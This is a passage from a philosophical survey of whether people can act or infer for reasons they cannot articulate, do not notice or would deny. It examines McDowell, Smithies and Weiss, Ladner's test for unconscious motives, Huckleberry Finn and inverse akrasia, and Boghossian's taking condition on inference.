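Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, accepts a much weaker version of the second premise. A person must represent a consideration as counting in favour of what she does, but she need not believe that it does or think of it in those terms. It is enough that, from her point of view, the action has something in its favour. If either Singh or Silverstein is right, a person can respond to something as a reason without any thought that she would report as "this justifies that".

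Hofmann disputes the third premise. He first asks why a capacity should matter when nobody uses it. A bridge's unused capacity to carry a heavy load does affect whether it is safe today, but a football team wins by the goals it scores, not by those it could have scored. McDowell has to show that responding to reasons depends on an unused capacity in the way the bridge's safety does, and Hofmann finds no argument for this in McDowell's work. Perhaps the ability to reflect matters to whether we hold someone accountable, but not to whether she has responded to a reason.

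Hofmann's main argument concerns a woman who sees a grey object and believes that it is grey. For McDowell, her reason is that she sees the object to be grey, which she would not do in an illusion. Hofmann argues that she cannot tell by introspection that she has this reason, because whether she sees the object to be grey or suffers an illusion depends on processes in her visual system that she cannot inspect. If she had to ask someone else, perception would no longer give her knowledge by itself. If she relied on knowing that the light was good, she would need to have perceived that too, and the same problem would arise. McDowell's requirement would therefore rule out most of what we ordinarily know by looking.

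The argument depends on the step from what happens in an illusion to what happens when perception works. The woman would not notice an illusion. But a dreamer may be unable to tell that she is not awake, and it doesn't follow that nobody who is awake can tell that she is. McDowell holds that perception, when it works, puts people in a position to know that they are perceiving. Hofmann would have to show that this is impossible even when perception works, and the fact that people are sometimes fooled does not show it.

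Hofmann also considers the view that her reason is the object's greyness, not her seeing it. He replies that she could not recognise this as her reason for believing that the object is grey unless she already knew that it was grey. This circle looks harder for McDowell to escape, but it arises because the reason and the belief have the same content. When the driver signals because there is a cyclist behind her, the cyclist's presence is her reason for signalling, not for believing that the cyclist is there. Someone who required reflection only for action, and explained perceptual knowledge in some other way, could avoid the circle.

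Hofmann proposes replacing McDowell's view with one in which rationality has two layers. The basic layer is a learned competence in doing and believing what the facts support. The second layer, which people achieve only some of the time, is knowing that one's reason is a reason.

### Reasons that reflection can reach

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss return to Quinn's man who turns on radios and imagine him asking himself why he does it. He doesn't feel like listening, he takes no pleasure in turning the switch, and it benefits nobody. He notices that he keeps doing it, but that doesn't count in favour of doing it. He concludes that he has no reason to turn them on, and this seems the only sensible conclusion.

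If he could have a reason that reflection could not reveal to him, it would not follow that he is right. Smithies and Weiss rule this out with what they call the *reflective access constraint*: someone has a reason to do something only if it is rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has one. The constraint concerns only normative reasons that bear on what is rational given a person's own information. If a glass contains petrol but the drinker has good grounds for thinking it is gin, it is rational for her to drink it, though inadvisable. So the constraint is compatible with the surprise party giving Nate a reason to go home. It also does not directly settle what a motivating reason is. If it is correct, a consideration that reflection could not reveal might still move someone to act, but it could not make her action rational.

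Smithies and Weiss offer three arguments for the constraint:

- It explains other cases besides the radio man. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter", who reliably forms true beliefs about objects in the blind part of his visual field without consciously seeing them. Unless he has evidence that he is reliable, he seems to have no reason for these beliefs.
- It is irrational to do something while doubting that it is rational to do it. If reasons could lie beyond reflection, someone might have good reason to act and also be quite rational in denying that she had any.
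- A rational belief or intention should be able to withstand fully rational reflection. It might not, if the reasons for it were ones that reflection could not find.

They also explain how a reason can meet the constraint without coming to mind at the time. Someone who dislikes tomatoes may avoid them at a salad bar while absorbed in a conversation. If she thought about eating one, she would feel the aversion, and that feeling would show her that she has a reason, whereas the radio man has no such feeling.

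The radio man is weaker evidence for the constraint than he first appears. Smithies and Weiss acknowledge that the constraint doesn't explain why he has no reason, which they attribute to his lack of feeling. Quinn thought the man has no reason because he doesn't think turning on radios leads to anything good, while the philosopher Michael Smith thinks it is because he wouldn't like the result. On any of these explanations, the man has no reason at all, not even a hidden one that reflection fails to reach. The super-blindsighter is a better test, because something in him does track the facts.

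Setiya's law student shows that the constraint is also less demanding than it sounds. If he thought about it, he could easily notice that he is lethargic and gets poor grades, and that this favours leaving. He therefore *has* these reasons, even if he never connects them with his decision. The constraint leaves open whether he leaves for those reasons.

Smithies and Weiss deny that people must be able to articulate their reasons. Dr Watson has the same evidence as Sherlock Holmes, so it supports the same conclusion for him, even though only Holmes can work out who the murderer is. Smithies and Weiss also accept that their constraint leads to an endless regress, since a reason to act comes with a reason to believe that one has it, and so on. But the person only needs to have reason to believe each thing in the series, without actually thinking it, so the regress does not stop her from acting.

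For the tennis player, the result depends on how she detects the spin. If the ball's flight makes her feel drawn to turn her wrist, reflection could find that feeling, even if she has no words for it. If only unconscious vision registers the spin, she is in the super-blindsighter's position, at least until she learns that she can trust her wrist. Requiring something that reflection could find is the kind of further condition that could separate the turn of her wrist from the calculation of distance.

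### Animals and young children

All four arguments face an objection from creatures that cannot talk, or can barely do so:

1. Young children and some animals do things, and believe things, for reasons.
2. They cannot state those reasons, or step back from them, or judge that one thing supports another.
3. So none of these abilities is necessary for having a reason or acting for one.

Smithies gives the example of a child who hears the front door open and concludes that her father is home. A toddler with only a few words can show that she has drawn this conclusion by saying "Dada!", and a dog can show something similar by fetching a ball to play with. Smithies argues that it is natural to say that they know who is at the door, because this explains what they do next, and that it is hard to see how they could know it without inferring it from the sound. (He is arguing here against Boghossian's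 taking condition.)

The sound might merely trigger the word. We can test this as we did with the tennis stroke, by changing the facts. If the toddler says "Dada!" whenever the door opens, even when her father is already sitting next to her, she has probably just learned to associate the word with the sound. If she instead looks puzzled, or names someone else who is out, then what she says depends on what the sound is evidence for, even if she doesn't know the word "evidence".

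A defender of the demand can deny the first premise. According to Silverstein, many philosophers hold that animals act but cannot act for reasons. Their best argument is that we don't criticise toddlers or dogs for reasoning badly. Smithies replies that we don't blame them for their actions either, though they plainly act for good or bad reasons, so being responsible must take more than acting for reasons. If Smithies is right, toddlers also undermine Silverstein's objection to Setiya, because they act for reasons but are not open to criticism for acting on bad ones.

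Singh instead denies the second premise. He insists that if small children and animals act for reasons, then they have the concept of one thing's counting in favour of another. This is consistent, but his only ground for crediting the dog with the concept is that the dog acts for reasons. We therefore can't use the concept to decide whether a doubtful case, such as the player's wrist, involves a reason.

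A more informative reply begins with three claims that seem to conflict. Being moved by a reason involves recognising it, infants can be moved by reasons, and infants cannot make judgements about reasons. The claims conflict only if judgement is the sole way to recognise a reason. Some philosophers suggest that people can also *experience* something as a reason, much as they can see that something is red before they can think about colours. An infant could then experience her hunger as a reason to eat without judging that it is one. This fits Smithies and Weiss's view that hungry animals have a reason to look for food even if they cannot form beliefs about its value. But their constraint now applies to creatures that cannot reflect at all. They can treat a hungry dog as they treat Watson, by saying that it has something that would make a belief about its reasons rational, although it cannot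 form that belief. A reason can then meet the constraint without being accessible in the ordinary sense, because the dog will never ask itself why it is looking for food.

Anscombe herself discusses intention in animals, and she treats "intentional" as relating to a form of description of events. Frey points out that Anscombe also thinks observers can typically tell what others intend. On this reading, someone watching the dog can ask why it is fetching the ball, and the dog's owner can answer.

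Defenders of Sellars and McDowell can also reply that learning to talk changes what it is to have a reason. The toddler's reasons, if she has any, would then be of a simpler kind, and we could conclude nothing about adults from her case. Hofmann disagrees because he thinks adults keep the basic competence and add reflection to it. The toddler's later development seems to support him. At five she will be able to say that she knows her father is home because she heard the door, but she already responded to that sound in the same way at eighteen months. It would be odd if the sound became her reason only once she could say so.

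### What each argument requires

Anscombe's argument supports requiring awareness of the action, but not of the reason. Korsgaard and McDowell's argument supports requiring scrutiny. Scrutiny requires some access to the ground, but a person can test a ground without putting it into words, as the driver does if she looks more closely at the parked van that "looked wrong". Smithies and Weiss's argument supports requiring that the ground be accessible. Only the argument from Sellars and Brandom supports requiring that reasons can be stated, and it shows at most that someone who has reasons must be able to state some of them.

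## Can something a person would deny be her reason?

People sometimes sincerely deny a ground they act on, rather than merely failing to state it. A man who gives to a beggar so that others will see him would be insulted if a friend told him so. In 2005 the journal *Philosophy, Psychiatry, & Psychology* published an exchange about such reasons. Matthews, Glas and the psychoanalyst R. D. Hinshelwood each replied to an article by Church that set out her puzzle about ignorance of one's own reasons.

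Matthews says that some of our reasons are so deeply hidden that we need other people's help to find them, and that everyone knew this long before Freud. He thinks the idea looks strange only to those who follow Descartes in treating the mind and consciousness as the same thing. People and other animals act for reasons because they have purposes, and a purpose need not be conscious.

As Matthews says, we understand such explanations easily, but this doesn't show that they give reasons. "He gave because he was drunk" is as easy to understand as "he gave because he wanted people to admire him", but it doesn't give his reason. Matthews also says that someone who claims to have acted on impulse just means that he doesn't know why he acted. But the person could equally mean that he didn't act for any reason. Church wanted to know how to tell these two cases apart.

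According to Glas, Church asked when it is legitimate to attribute a reason to someone who is unaware of it, and how that reason can be normative for her, meaning that it has a claim on her rather than just causing her to act. Church's answer to the first question is to look for beliefs and desires that together make practical sense of the behaviour, as we already do with animals. But people can withhold assent, lie and recognise their own mistakes, which Church thinks animals cannot do. Once someone can reply "no, that isn't why", it is less obvious that a reason is hers just because it fits what she did.

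Church distinguishes between having access to a reason and recognising it as one. The giver, for example, may know that passers-by will think better of him, and may agree that this would be pleasant, but he denies that he gave *because* of it. Someone else might admit that a thing moved her but deny that it counted in favour of what she did. These two kinds of denial need separate treatment. Freud's patients typically deny what moved them, whereas Huckleberry Finn, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, seems to deny that anything favoured what he did.

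### What the feeling of getting it right can show

Church thinks that some reasons go unrecognised because they work differently from conscious thoughts. She models them on spatial thinking, which she says tends to ignore the difference between a symbol and what it stands for. Hinshelwood was sympathetic but saw a gap between an animal finding its way about and a person thinking without words, which he proposed to fill with Freud's account of infancy. A baby swallows what feels good and spits out what feels bad, and later *imagines* taking in whatever seems good and expelling whatever seems bad. In this way the space of the body becomes the space of the mind. Church replied that this may explain how people get the sense of having a mind, but that a creature can have a mind without that sense. A cat can want things, believe things and realise that it has taken a wrong turn without picturing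 anything inside itself.

Glas asked what makes a reason of this kind hold for the person herself. He found it too vague to say that a unifying self stands behind all of a person's mental operations, and that spatial reasoning is hers because of its relation to that self, since this doesn't explain what the self contributes. Church instead relied on emotion, which ties our beliefs and desires to the body and so gets us to act. Glas replied that this explains why a person feels an urge, but that an urge has no authority over her. This was one side of the dilemma he put to Church. Church took the other side and relied on the feeling of getting something right.

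That feeling may be enough for the cat, but it is little help with reasons that people deny. The giver also feels that he is getting something right when he gives the money. He thinks he is acting on his principles, and giving would feel the same if he were wrong about that. The feeling is about what he is doing, so it doesn't help settle his dispute with his friend about his reason for doing it.

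### Freud's patients

In Freud's technical sense, an unconscious wish is one that a person cannot become aware of without analysis. In the 1981 thesis *Reason, Motivation and Behaviour*, Burwood argues that Freud obscured what his discovery meant for the theory of reasons. Freud had trained as a physiologist and described unconscious states as simple causes. He drew his evidence almost entirely from neurotic and disturbed patients. He also defined unconscious processes as irrational, which ruled out asking whether someone might act rationally on an unconscious motive.

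Glas has a similar complaint. He describes Freud's theory as a kind of hydraulics and thinks it has no place for beliefs, because believing something requires the ability to assent or dissent on the basis of evidence. Burwood draws a different lesson from this. He keeps Freud's observations, discards the theory, and finds that the cases vary as much as conscious ones do. He thinks that slips of the tongue are merely caused, that some other unconsciously motivated acts are purposeful but irrational, and that some are fully rational. Of the notions he examines, only acting *reasonably* requires awareness of some of one's reasons, and he thinks even people with unconscious motives can sometimes have that awareness.

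Glas looks instead to therapy. Until somebody addresses them, he says, unconscious reasons are "frozen" and exist only hypothetically, although they influence what the patient feels and does. He denies that an analyst finds them as one might open a sealed pot and look inside. His example is a patient with a lump in her throat. She may come to notice that she has difficulty speaking, then that she is anxious, then that she both wants to say something and feels forbidden to, and finally that she is treating the analyst as a parent who forbids it. The therapist has to assume from the start that the lump means something, before anything shows that it does.

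Glas could mean either of two things by "hypothetical". At one point he says that the rationality of these reasons only becomes *apparent* in therapy, and Matthews could agree with that. But Glas also says that meaning and normativity emerge in the act of uncovering, which suggests that they were not there before. This second reading is much harder to accept. Two women might leave their husbands because of the same unacknowledged wish. One later accepts the wish as her own in analysis, and the other dies in an accident before her first appointment. The second reading seems to imply that only the first woman left for a reason, which would be odd.

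McConnell and Pickering (2005), in *Clinical Practice, Science, and the Unconscious*, seem to feel the same difficulty. They say that therapist and client together "construct a story". In their example, an office worker who lives in fear of his boss comes to see that the boss reminds him of a threatening figure from his childhood. Yet they insist that this connection was already operating before anyone stated it. That is surely right, but causes as well as reasons can operate unnoticed. The resemblance might cause his fear even if he does not take it to make the boss dangerous.

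### Ladner's test

Ladner, in *Unconscious motives and intentional action*, proposes a test that does not depend on whether the person ever goes into therapy. He is concerned with *deeply* unconscious motives, which persist over time and which their owner cannot easily retrieve at will. Such a motive contributes to the intention with which she acts if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a cause of her action.
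2. If she were self-aware and honest about it, she would believe that it constituted her reason for that action.

(By a motive Ladner mainly means a belief and a desire, like Davidson's pairs.)

His main example is Brutus, who believes that Caesar means to destroy the Republic and wants to save it. Brutus also envies Caesar's popularity without knowing it. Unconsciously, he wants the same acclaim and believes he will get it by killing Caesar and becoming the saviour of the Republic. His envy strengthens his resolve but plays no part in the reasons he gives himself, so at first it seems to be only a cause. The same would be true if he briefly noticed the envy but sincerely took it for a shameful flaw with no bearing on his plans.

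Ladner thinks this leaves something out. Nothing is irrational about how Brutus's hidden desire and belief fit together, since wanting what another man has can give someone a reason for murder. If Brutus faced his envy honestly, he might recoil and call off the plot, but he would still see that the envy had given him a reason. He did not choose to be ignorant of it, and Ladner warns against confusing this lack of insight with a fault in the motive itself.

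In another example, Ladner imagines building a birdhouse because he loves birds and wants to feed and watch them. He also wants to get away from his wife and children, and he would not be building it otherwise, but he is unaware of this. As he hammers, he notices that nobody is bothering him and considers this a welcome side effect. If he were self-aware and honest, he would correctly believe that he was building the birdhouse to be left in peace. Ladner concludes that the hidden wish contributes more to his intention than his love of birds does.

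Some hidden motives fail the test. Ladner imagines that John Wilkes Booth, who shot Abraham Lincoln, unconsciously associated the president with his own father, a famous actor whom he admired and resented. Years later, in prison, Booth reads Freud and correctly concludes that resentment of his father helped make him want Lincoln dead. He still wouldn't say this was one of his reasons, because he never thought it made sense to kill one man in place of another. Ladner then imagines a Booth who unconsciously craved more fame than his father and brother had won on the stage, and who believed that a killing in a theatre would bring it. This Booth would recognise that he had a reason to kill Lincoln in such a spectacular way, even if the discovery appalled him.

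The Booth who confuses Lincoln with his father is the hardest case for Church. If unconscious thought ignores the difference between a symbol and what it stands for, then in unconscious thought killing Lincoln might *be* killing his father, and the deed would follow from the wish. She could count this as reasoning. But she has also accepted that unconscious reasoning must be judged by the standards of conscious thought, and by those standards this reasoning is terrible. She could reply that terrible reasoning is still reasoning, as it often is when people do it consciously. Ladner's test rules out that reply because it lets the conscious Booth decide what counts as a reason for the unconscious one. This is reasonable if a reason has to be intelligible to the whole person, but it would not convince anyone who thought that the unconscious has its own standards.

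### Does acknowledgement reveal the reason or create it?

Ladner's test depends on what Brutus would believe if he were different, and one might worry that the difference is what makes the envy his reason. Everything turns on how much "self-aware" includes. If it includes knowing which of his motives were his reasons, the test cannot fail, but it is also useless, since we would need to know the answer in order to apply it. Suppose instead that Brutus learns only that he was envious and that his envy helped to cause the plot. He must then judge for himself whether it was his reason, and he could be honest and still get it wrong. A man who is hard on himself may seize on the worst motive he can find, and a suggestible patient may adopt whatever her analyst proposes. (People misreport their reasons even when they have nothing to hide.)

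Setiya describes a law student who leaves because his lethargy and poor grades unconsciously move him, but denies that these were the student's reasons. If a friend explained this influence to the student, he might well say "so that's why I left", and he would then pass Ladner's test. But he could say this whether or not Setiya is right, so his saying it wouldn't settle the question.

Ladner argues that an honest Brutus would see that envy gave him *a* reason to want Caesar dead, and moves rather quickly from this to the claim that Brutus plotted for that reason. The second claim doesn't follow, even if envy was among the causes. Envy might have made him too ready to believe every rumour about Caesar's ambitions. It would then explain why he joined the plot, and he could honestly agree that Caesar's death stood to bring him acclaim, but he would have plotted only to save the Republic.

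The plot itself is better evidence, and we can vary its facts as we did with the tennis player's stroke. Suppose somebody offers to poison Caesar quietly, so that the Republic is safe and nobody ever learns whom to thank. If Brutus keeps raising flimsy objections to every plan that would leave him in obscurity, the prospect of acclaim is guiding him. If he accepts the poison with relief, it probably isn't. Similarly, suppose the birdhouse builder's family goes away for a week. If he builds for the birds, he has seven free days to work, but if he builds for peace and quiet, he may not pick up his hammer until his family returns. Booth's choice of a theatre is less clear because, as Ladner notes, he also knew the president's box would be poorly guarded. We would have to ask whether he would have passed up an equally easy shot on an empty road.

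Evidence of this sort concerns what was guiding the person when he acted, so nothing he says or accepts afterwards can create it. Acknowledging a motive can still change what happens next. Ladner imagines that a sufficiently self-absorbed Booth, on discovering his craving for fame before the murder, might have embraced it and so had a conscious reason for going ahead. But acknowledgement does not always have that effect. Burwood describes people who learn of an unconscious motive, accept that it explains their behaviour, and keep acting on it while the explanation still feels alien to them. If acknowledging a motive turned it into a reason, it should have made a difference to these people.

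Ladner's second condition is still worth keeping. A hidden wish is not someone's reason just because it guides what she does, as the example of the man who turns on radios showed, and it helps to ask whether she could see any point in acting on it. But the condition works better for excluding motives like that of the Booth who confuses Lincoln with his father than for proving that envy was Brutus's reason.

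### Huckleberry Finn on the raft

Huck's case is different because he knows what he is doing and what he feels. In chapter 16 of Twain's novel, he is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck is horrified that he is helping to deprive a woman who never harmed him of her property. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck struggles to tell the truth, but says the man is white. He returns to the raft convinced that he has done wrong.

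Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, interprets this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. He notes that every argument in the episode supports Huck's conscience. Huck thinks about what he owes Miss Watson, and about the man who owns Jim's children, whom Jim plans to steal if he cannot buy them. When Jim calls out that Huck is his only friend, Huck feels sick and paddles more slowly, without considering the claims of friendship. He doesn't weigh anything up at the critical moment, and he attributes his failure to weakness. For Bennett, sympathy is a feeling, distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do.

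Bennett shows that Huck has no *argument* for protecting Jim, but Huck may still have a reason. By Bennett's definition, sympathy includes pity over someone's loneliness and horror at his pain, so it is directed at something about the other person. Bennett compares Huck with a mother who won't hand over her frightened, sick child to a doctor. She is wrong to hold on to him, but his terror is surely what she is responding to, and it does carry some weight. Huck's paddling slackens just as Jim says how much he trusts Huck, which looks more like a response to Jim's words than a passing bout of nausea.

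Nomy Arpaly goes further than Bennett. On her reading, Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes it right to help him. According to Harman's 2007 discussion of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue*, her central claim is that people deserve praise for responding to whatever features in fact make their action right. Huck does this even though he believes that turning Jim in would be right. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly supports the same point with an example of good deeds that earn no admiration. Madame Bovary sews clothes for the poor and sends them firewood, but Flaubert plainly doesn't admire her for it. If doing the right thing is not enough to earn admiration, what matters must be why the person does it, and on Arpaly's view Huck's reasons are good despite his opinion of them.

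In 1999 Arpaly and Schroeder called Huck's condition "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own judgement of what is best, and it is inverse when the act is better than the judgement. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, observes that this alone is not unusual, since someone might do the right thing against her judgement out of fear or conformity. Arpaly and Schroeder attribute something more unusual to Huck, which is acting *for* a moral reason without being aware of it. Holton calls this moral blindsight.

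Holton doubts that Huck has it. Twain read the episode aloud on a tour in 1895, and his draft introduction described a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton takes this to mean that Huck's feeling for Jim already seems moral to Huck himself, and that his conscience only makes him feel bad whatever he does. Huck remarks that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Twain also recalled that, when he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. He believed that the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong", and he could not have explained why.

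If Holton is right, Huck resembles the driver who slowed down because a van "looked wrong". He is aware of something that favours protecting Jim but cannot put it into words or fit it into the morality he learned. That would make him a poor example of someone who denies her own reason. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton answers that philosophers want to know how real people's minds work, and that it is informative that philosophers have failed to produce a realistic case of moral blindsight.

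Arpaly does have another case, though Holton notes that she doesn't develop it. A young admirer of the novelist Ayn Rand believes that selfishness is right but is not selfish herself. To fill in the details, suppose she spends a weekend nursing a flatmate with a fever and explains that she is investing in someone who will owe her a favour. She then learns that the flatmate is emigrating on Monday and will never be able to repay her, but she stays anyway and gives a new, worse explanation. The flatmate's illness seems to be her reason, although she would deny both that it moved her and that another person's illness is any reason to help. The case seems quite realistic, since many people are kinder than their theories require.

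### Does Huck do the right thing by luck?

Even if Jim's humanity moves Huck, it may be an accident that what moves him is also what makes the act right. Coetsee raises this objection to accounts like Arpaly's in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*. On the version she considers, a person implicitly appreciates something as a moral reason for an action if it is one and caring about that thing for its own sake makes her want the action done.

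Coetsee gives an example to show that this isn't enough. Juliet sees Tybalt punch Benvolio in the eye. Disturbed by Benvolio's pain, she tries to make Tybalt stop, although she can't say why he should and calls herself a softie. Silas also tries to stop Tybalt, but he is a psychopath of the kind philosophers imagine, numb to all moral considerations. He has a fetish about ending pain, much as someone else might have a fetish about popping purple balloons. Benvolio's pain is a reason to stop Tybalt, and Silas is concerned about it for its own sake, so he meets the condition as well as Juliet does. But Coetsee thinks Silas obviously doesn't appreciate the reason.

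She doesn't think a more demanding link between the person and the reason would help. Evolution might have given Silas a mental state that reliably occurs whenever someone is doing wrong, and he might find whatever triggers it merely weird. Or the sight of pain might make him itch, so that he helps people to relieve the itch. We could even suppose that he has all of Juliet's dispositions, but with the wrong feelings. But requiring people to be able to state their reasons would exclude Huck and Juliet along with Silas.

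Coetsee concludes that Juliet and Silas differ in what their experience is like. Juliet feels that Benvolio's pain *calls for* her, with authority, to step in, whereas Silas feels only pushed. Coetsee compares Juliet with Jasmine, a young jazz pianist who knows no music theory. When Jasmine hears the band play a G-seventh chord in a certain way, it seems to her to point towards a C-major-seventh, played in a particular way. She appreciates an aesthetic reason without having the concept of one. Coetsee suggests that Huck similarly has a visceral impression of something like Jim's equality as a person, and feels it directing him to help.

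This would explain how someone can respond to a reason *as* a reason while believing that she has none. A beggar may still strike a passer-by as having a claim on her after she has talked herself out of giving. Coetsee compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. An itch doesn't conflict with a person's judgement in this way, because it doesn't present anything as true.

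But Coetsee needs Huck to feel authority in Jim's words, and in Twain's text he feels it in his conscience. His conscience "scorched" him, and he tells himself that he has got to turn Jim in and can't get out of it. Jim's words weaken his resolve, which sounds more like a loss of strength than a summons. Perhaps a summons feels this way to a boy who has learned to regard it as weakness. If so, the feeling is much harder to identify than Jasmine's, and it is weak evidence that Huck was not simply lucky.

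It is also unclear whether Silas and Juliet differ only in how they feel. Suppose Silas could take a pill that stops the itch but leaves Benvolio in pain. If he takes it and goes home, his dispositions were never the same as Juliet's, since a pill that only cured her distress would not satisfy her. If he refuses it because Benvolio would still be hurt, the itch begins to look like an odd way of caring about Benvolio. The man with the fetish, who wants to end pain as others want to pop balloons, also differs from Juliet, because he would stop a surgeon from carrying out a painful operation to save Benvolio's eye. Arpaly can therefore answer much of the objection by looking at a wider range of cases, without appealing to a special feeling. The remaining case is a Silas who would do exactly what Juliet would do in every situation, and it is hard to be confident that he does the right thing by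 luck.

The wider range of cases matters for Huck because, on the raft, Jim's friendship and Jim's humanity usually favor the same actions. If Huck would have handed over a runaway he had never met, then he protected Jim because Jim was his friend. That is still a reason to protect Jim, but it is not the one Arpaly credits Huck with.

### Praise and blame for reasons people reject

Ladner thinks hidden motives affect how much we can blame people. He imagines a Booth who has deceived himself completely, who cares nothing for the South and kills only to become famous. Judged by his avowed reasons, this Booth has no real purpose and is almost like a sleepwalker. His hidden motive supplies the purpose, and it makes him a worse man than an assassin who sincerely believed he was acting justly. Ladner suspects that self-deceivers are usually at fault for deceiving themselves, but admits he has not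 argued for this. He also admits that a Booth who was unable to see through his own story might deserve less blame.

If a motive that Booth would deny can count against him, it seems only fair that one Huck rejects should count in his favour. But James Montmarquet argues that Huck does not deserve praise, because he does not believe he should help Jim and so cannot be acting on that belief. Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, rejects this claim. The dispute is partly about which concern earns praise. Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, distinguishes a concern to do what is right, whatever that may be, from a concern for the things that make an action right, such as a person's wellbeing or autonomy. Huck's concern to do what is right counts against helping Jim, so if he deserves praise, it must be for his concern for Jim.

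The result of Ladner's own test depends on what Huck is asked. Even if he were self-aware and honest, he would keep his beliefs about slavery. He might say that he lied to the two men because Jim was counting on him and he couldn't bear to let him down, but he would deny that this was a *good* reason. He would be like Setiya's man in the burning house, who explains why he ran without claiming that it justified him. So Jim's trust could be Huck's reason for lying even if Montmarquet is right that Huck deserves no praise.

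## Does inferring require seeing that the conclusion follows?

People act on grounds they did not think of, and they draw conclusions on such grounds too. Whether this is reasoning depends on what an inference is. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) starts from an example in which he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He also knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. He concludes that the streets are wet, and this affects which shoes he puts on.

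A thought about rain can lead to the thought that the streets are wet without any inference, since rain might just remind someone of wet streets. Boghossian therefore proposes the *taking condition*, which says that someone who infers must take her premises to support her conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because she takes them to support it. So a person who reached the conclusion first and only then noticed that it followed would not meet the condition.

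In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from merely *treating* them as if they did. Someone who walks across a frozen pond treats the ice as thick enough to hold her, though she may never have thought about its thickness. But to *take* the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet, she must somehow represent to herself that it does. As Smithies points out, if "taking" just meant whatever turns a series of thoughts into an inference, the claim that inferring requires taking would be true but empty.

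Boghossian also limits what he means by inference. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes System 1 thinking, which is quick, automatic and effortless, from System 2 thinking, which takes attention and effort. Noticing that one object is further away than another is System 1, and checking a complicated proof is System 2. The thought about the streets is quick and nearly effortless, but Boghossian regards it as conscious, voluntary and something the whole person does. He calls it "System 1.5", and says he is interested in reasoning that is "System 1.5 and up". He understands System 1 as subpersonal and involuntary, so the thinking he leaves out happens in a person without being something she does.

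Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, think this requirement is too strict. In their example, your roommate usually stays at her partner's, and the person who most often opens the door of your flat is a nosy landlord, who you know is abroad. You are so absorbed in reading Descartes that you don't consciously notice the door opening and closing, but when you look up, you believe your roommate is home. Mere association would presumably have made you think of the landlord. You seem to have used what you knew about his trip, although nothing about the process was conscious, slow or reflective.

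Boghossian could limit his topic to exclude this example, but then the taking condition would have no bearing on whether unconscious reasoning exists. To rule out unconscious reasoning, he needs to argue that nothing could be an inference without meeting the condition.

### What the condition is for

One argument for the condition is that it separates inference from association. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". He has not inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian thinks this is because he doesn't take his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering.

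Smithies thinks the example needs more detail. Most likely the man already believed that the world is full of suffering, and the thought that he was having fun merely brought it to mind. In that case he made no inference, because his belief does not rest on that thought. If we stipulate that he forms a new belief, it is no longer clear that this is association. He could just be making an awful inference, as people do.

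Smithies also argues that association can involve taking. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and that these thoughts cause him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. This is plainly not an inference. But the same thoughts could also cause him, by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He would then believe the conclusion because he took the premise to support it, and he still would not have inferred it. Davidson's climber raised the same problem, that a state with the right content can cause something in the wrong way. Boghossian admits that the taking condition doesn't solve this problem. McHugh and Way suspect that whatever does solve it will also exclude the depressive, in which case the taking condition would not be needed to exclude him.

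The other main argument is that people can be held responsible for their reasoning. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, calls his view an "agential conception" of inference. We praise people for reasoning well and blame them for reasoning badly, which he thinks makes sense only if reasoning is something they do and could have done differently. On his view, people reason in order to find out what follows from what they believe, and he finds it hard to see how they could do that without some view about whether the conclusion follows.

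Smithies replies that we also blame people for ignoring what is in front of their eyes. Yet Boghossian himself accepts that someone can believe what she sees without taking her experience to support the belief. So being answerable for a belief doesn't generally require taking. McHugh and Way find a regress in the appeal to an aim. If someone infers because she believes that this inference would serve her aim, she has already done some practical reasoning. But practical reasoning has an aim too, so it would need earlier practical reasoning behind it, and she could never begin. (Smithies makes the same objection but credits it to the wrong pair of authors.)

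This leaves room for a weaker link between reasoning and being answerable for it. McAninch proposed that people are answerable for an action if, on learning their reason for it, they could accept the reason or reject it and change. We could say the same about conclusions. The man in the wet streets would then be answerable for his belief if he would give it up on learning that the rain had fallen in the next town. On this view, he need not have thought about whether his evidence supported the conclusion when he drew it.

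Boghossian also points out that some inferences seem impossible. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. He suggests this is because nobody could take the axioms to support the theorem without a proof or someone's word that there is one. McHugh and Way respond that we can equally ask why nobody could take the axioms to support it. Perhaps there are limits to how irrational people can be, and those limits might directly prevent the inference.

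### Two regresses

The condition also faces two regresses, both of which Boghossian recognised. He calls the first the *ingress* regress. It arises if taking is a kind of belief:

1. Inferring requires believing that the premises support the conclusion.
2. An inference can justify its conclusion only if this belief about support is justified.
3. The belief about support can be justified only by a further inference.
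4. By step 1, that inference requires another belief about support, which by steps 2 and 3 needs yet another inference to justify it, and so on without end.
5. So no inference could ever justify its conclusion.

The third step is the most questionable, since people seem to know some things without inferring them. McHugh and Way defend it with the example of someone who believes that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She cannot see this support the way she can see a fingerprint. She may know a general principle, such as that fingerprints on a weapon indicate who used it, but she must still apply it to the butler, which looks like inferring.

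The *egress* regress concerns what happens once she has the taking. It arises even if the taking is not a belief and needs no justification:

1. Someone accepts her premises and represents them as supporting her conclusion.
2. To reach the conclusion, she has to use this representation. She must move from "these premises support the conclusion" and "these premises are true" to the conclusion.
3. That move has the form of an inference.
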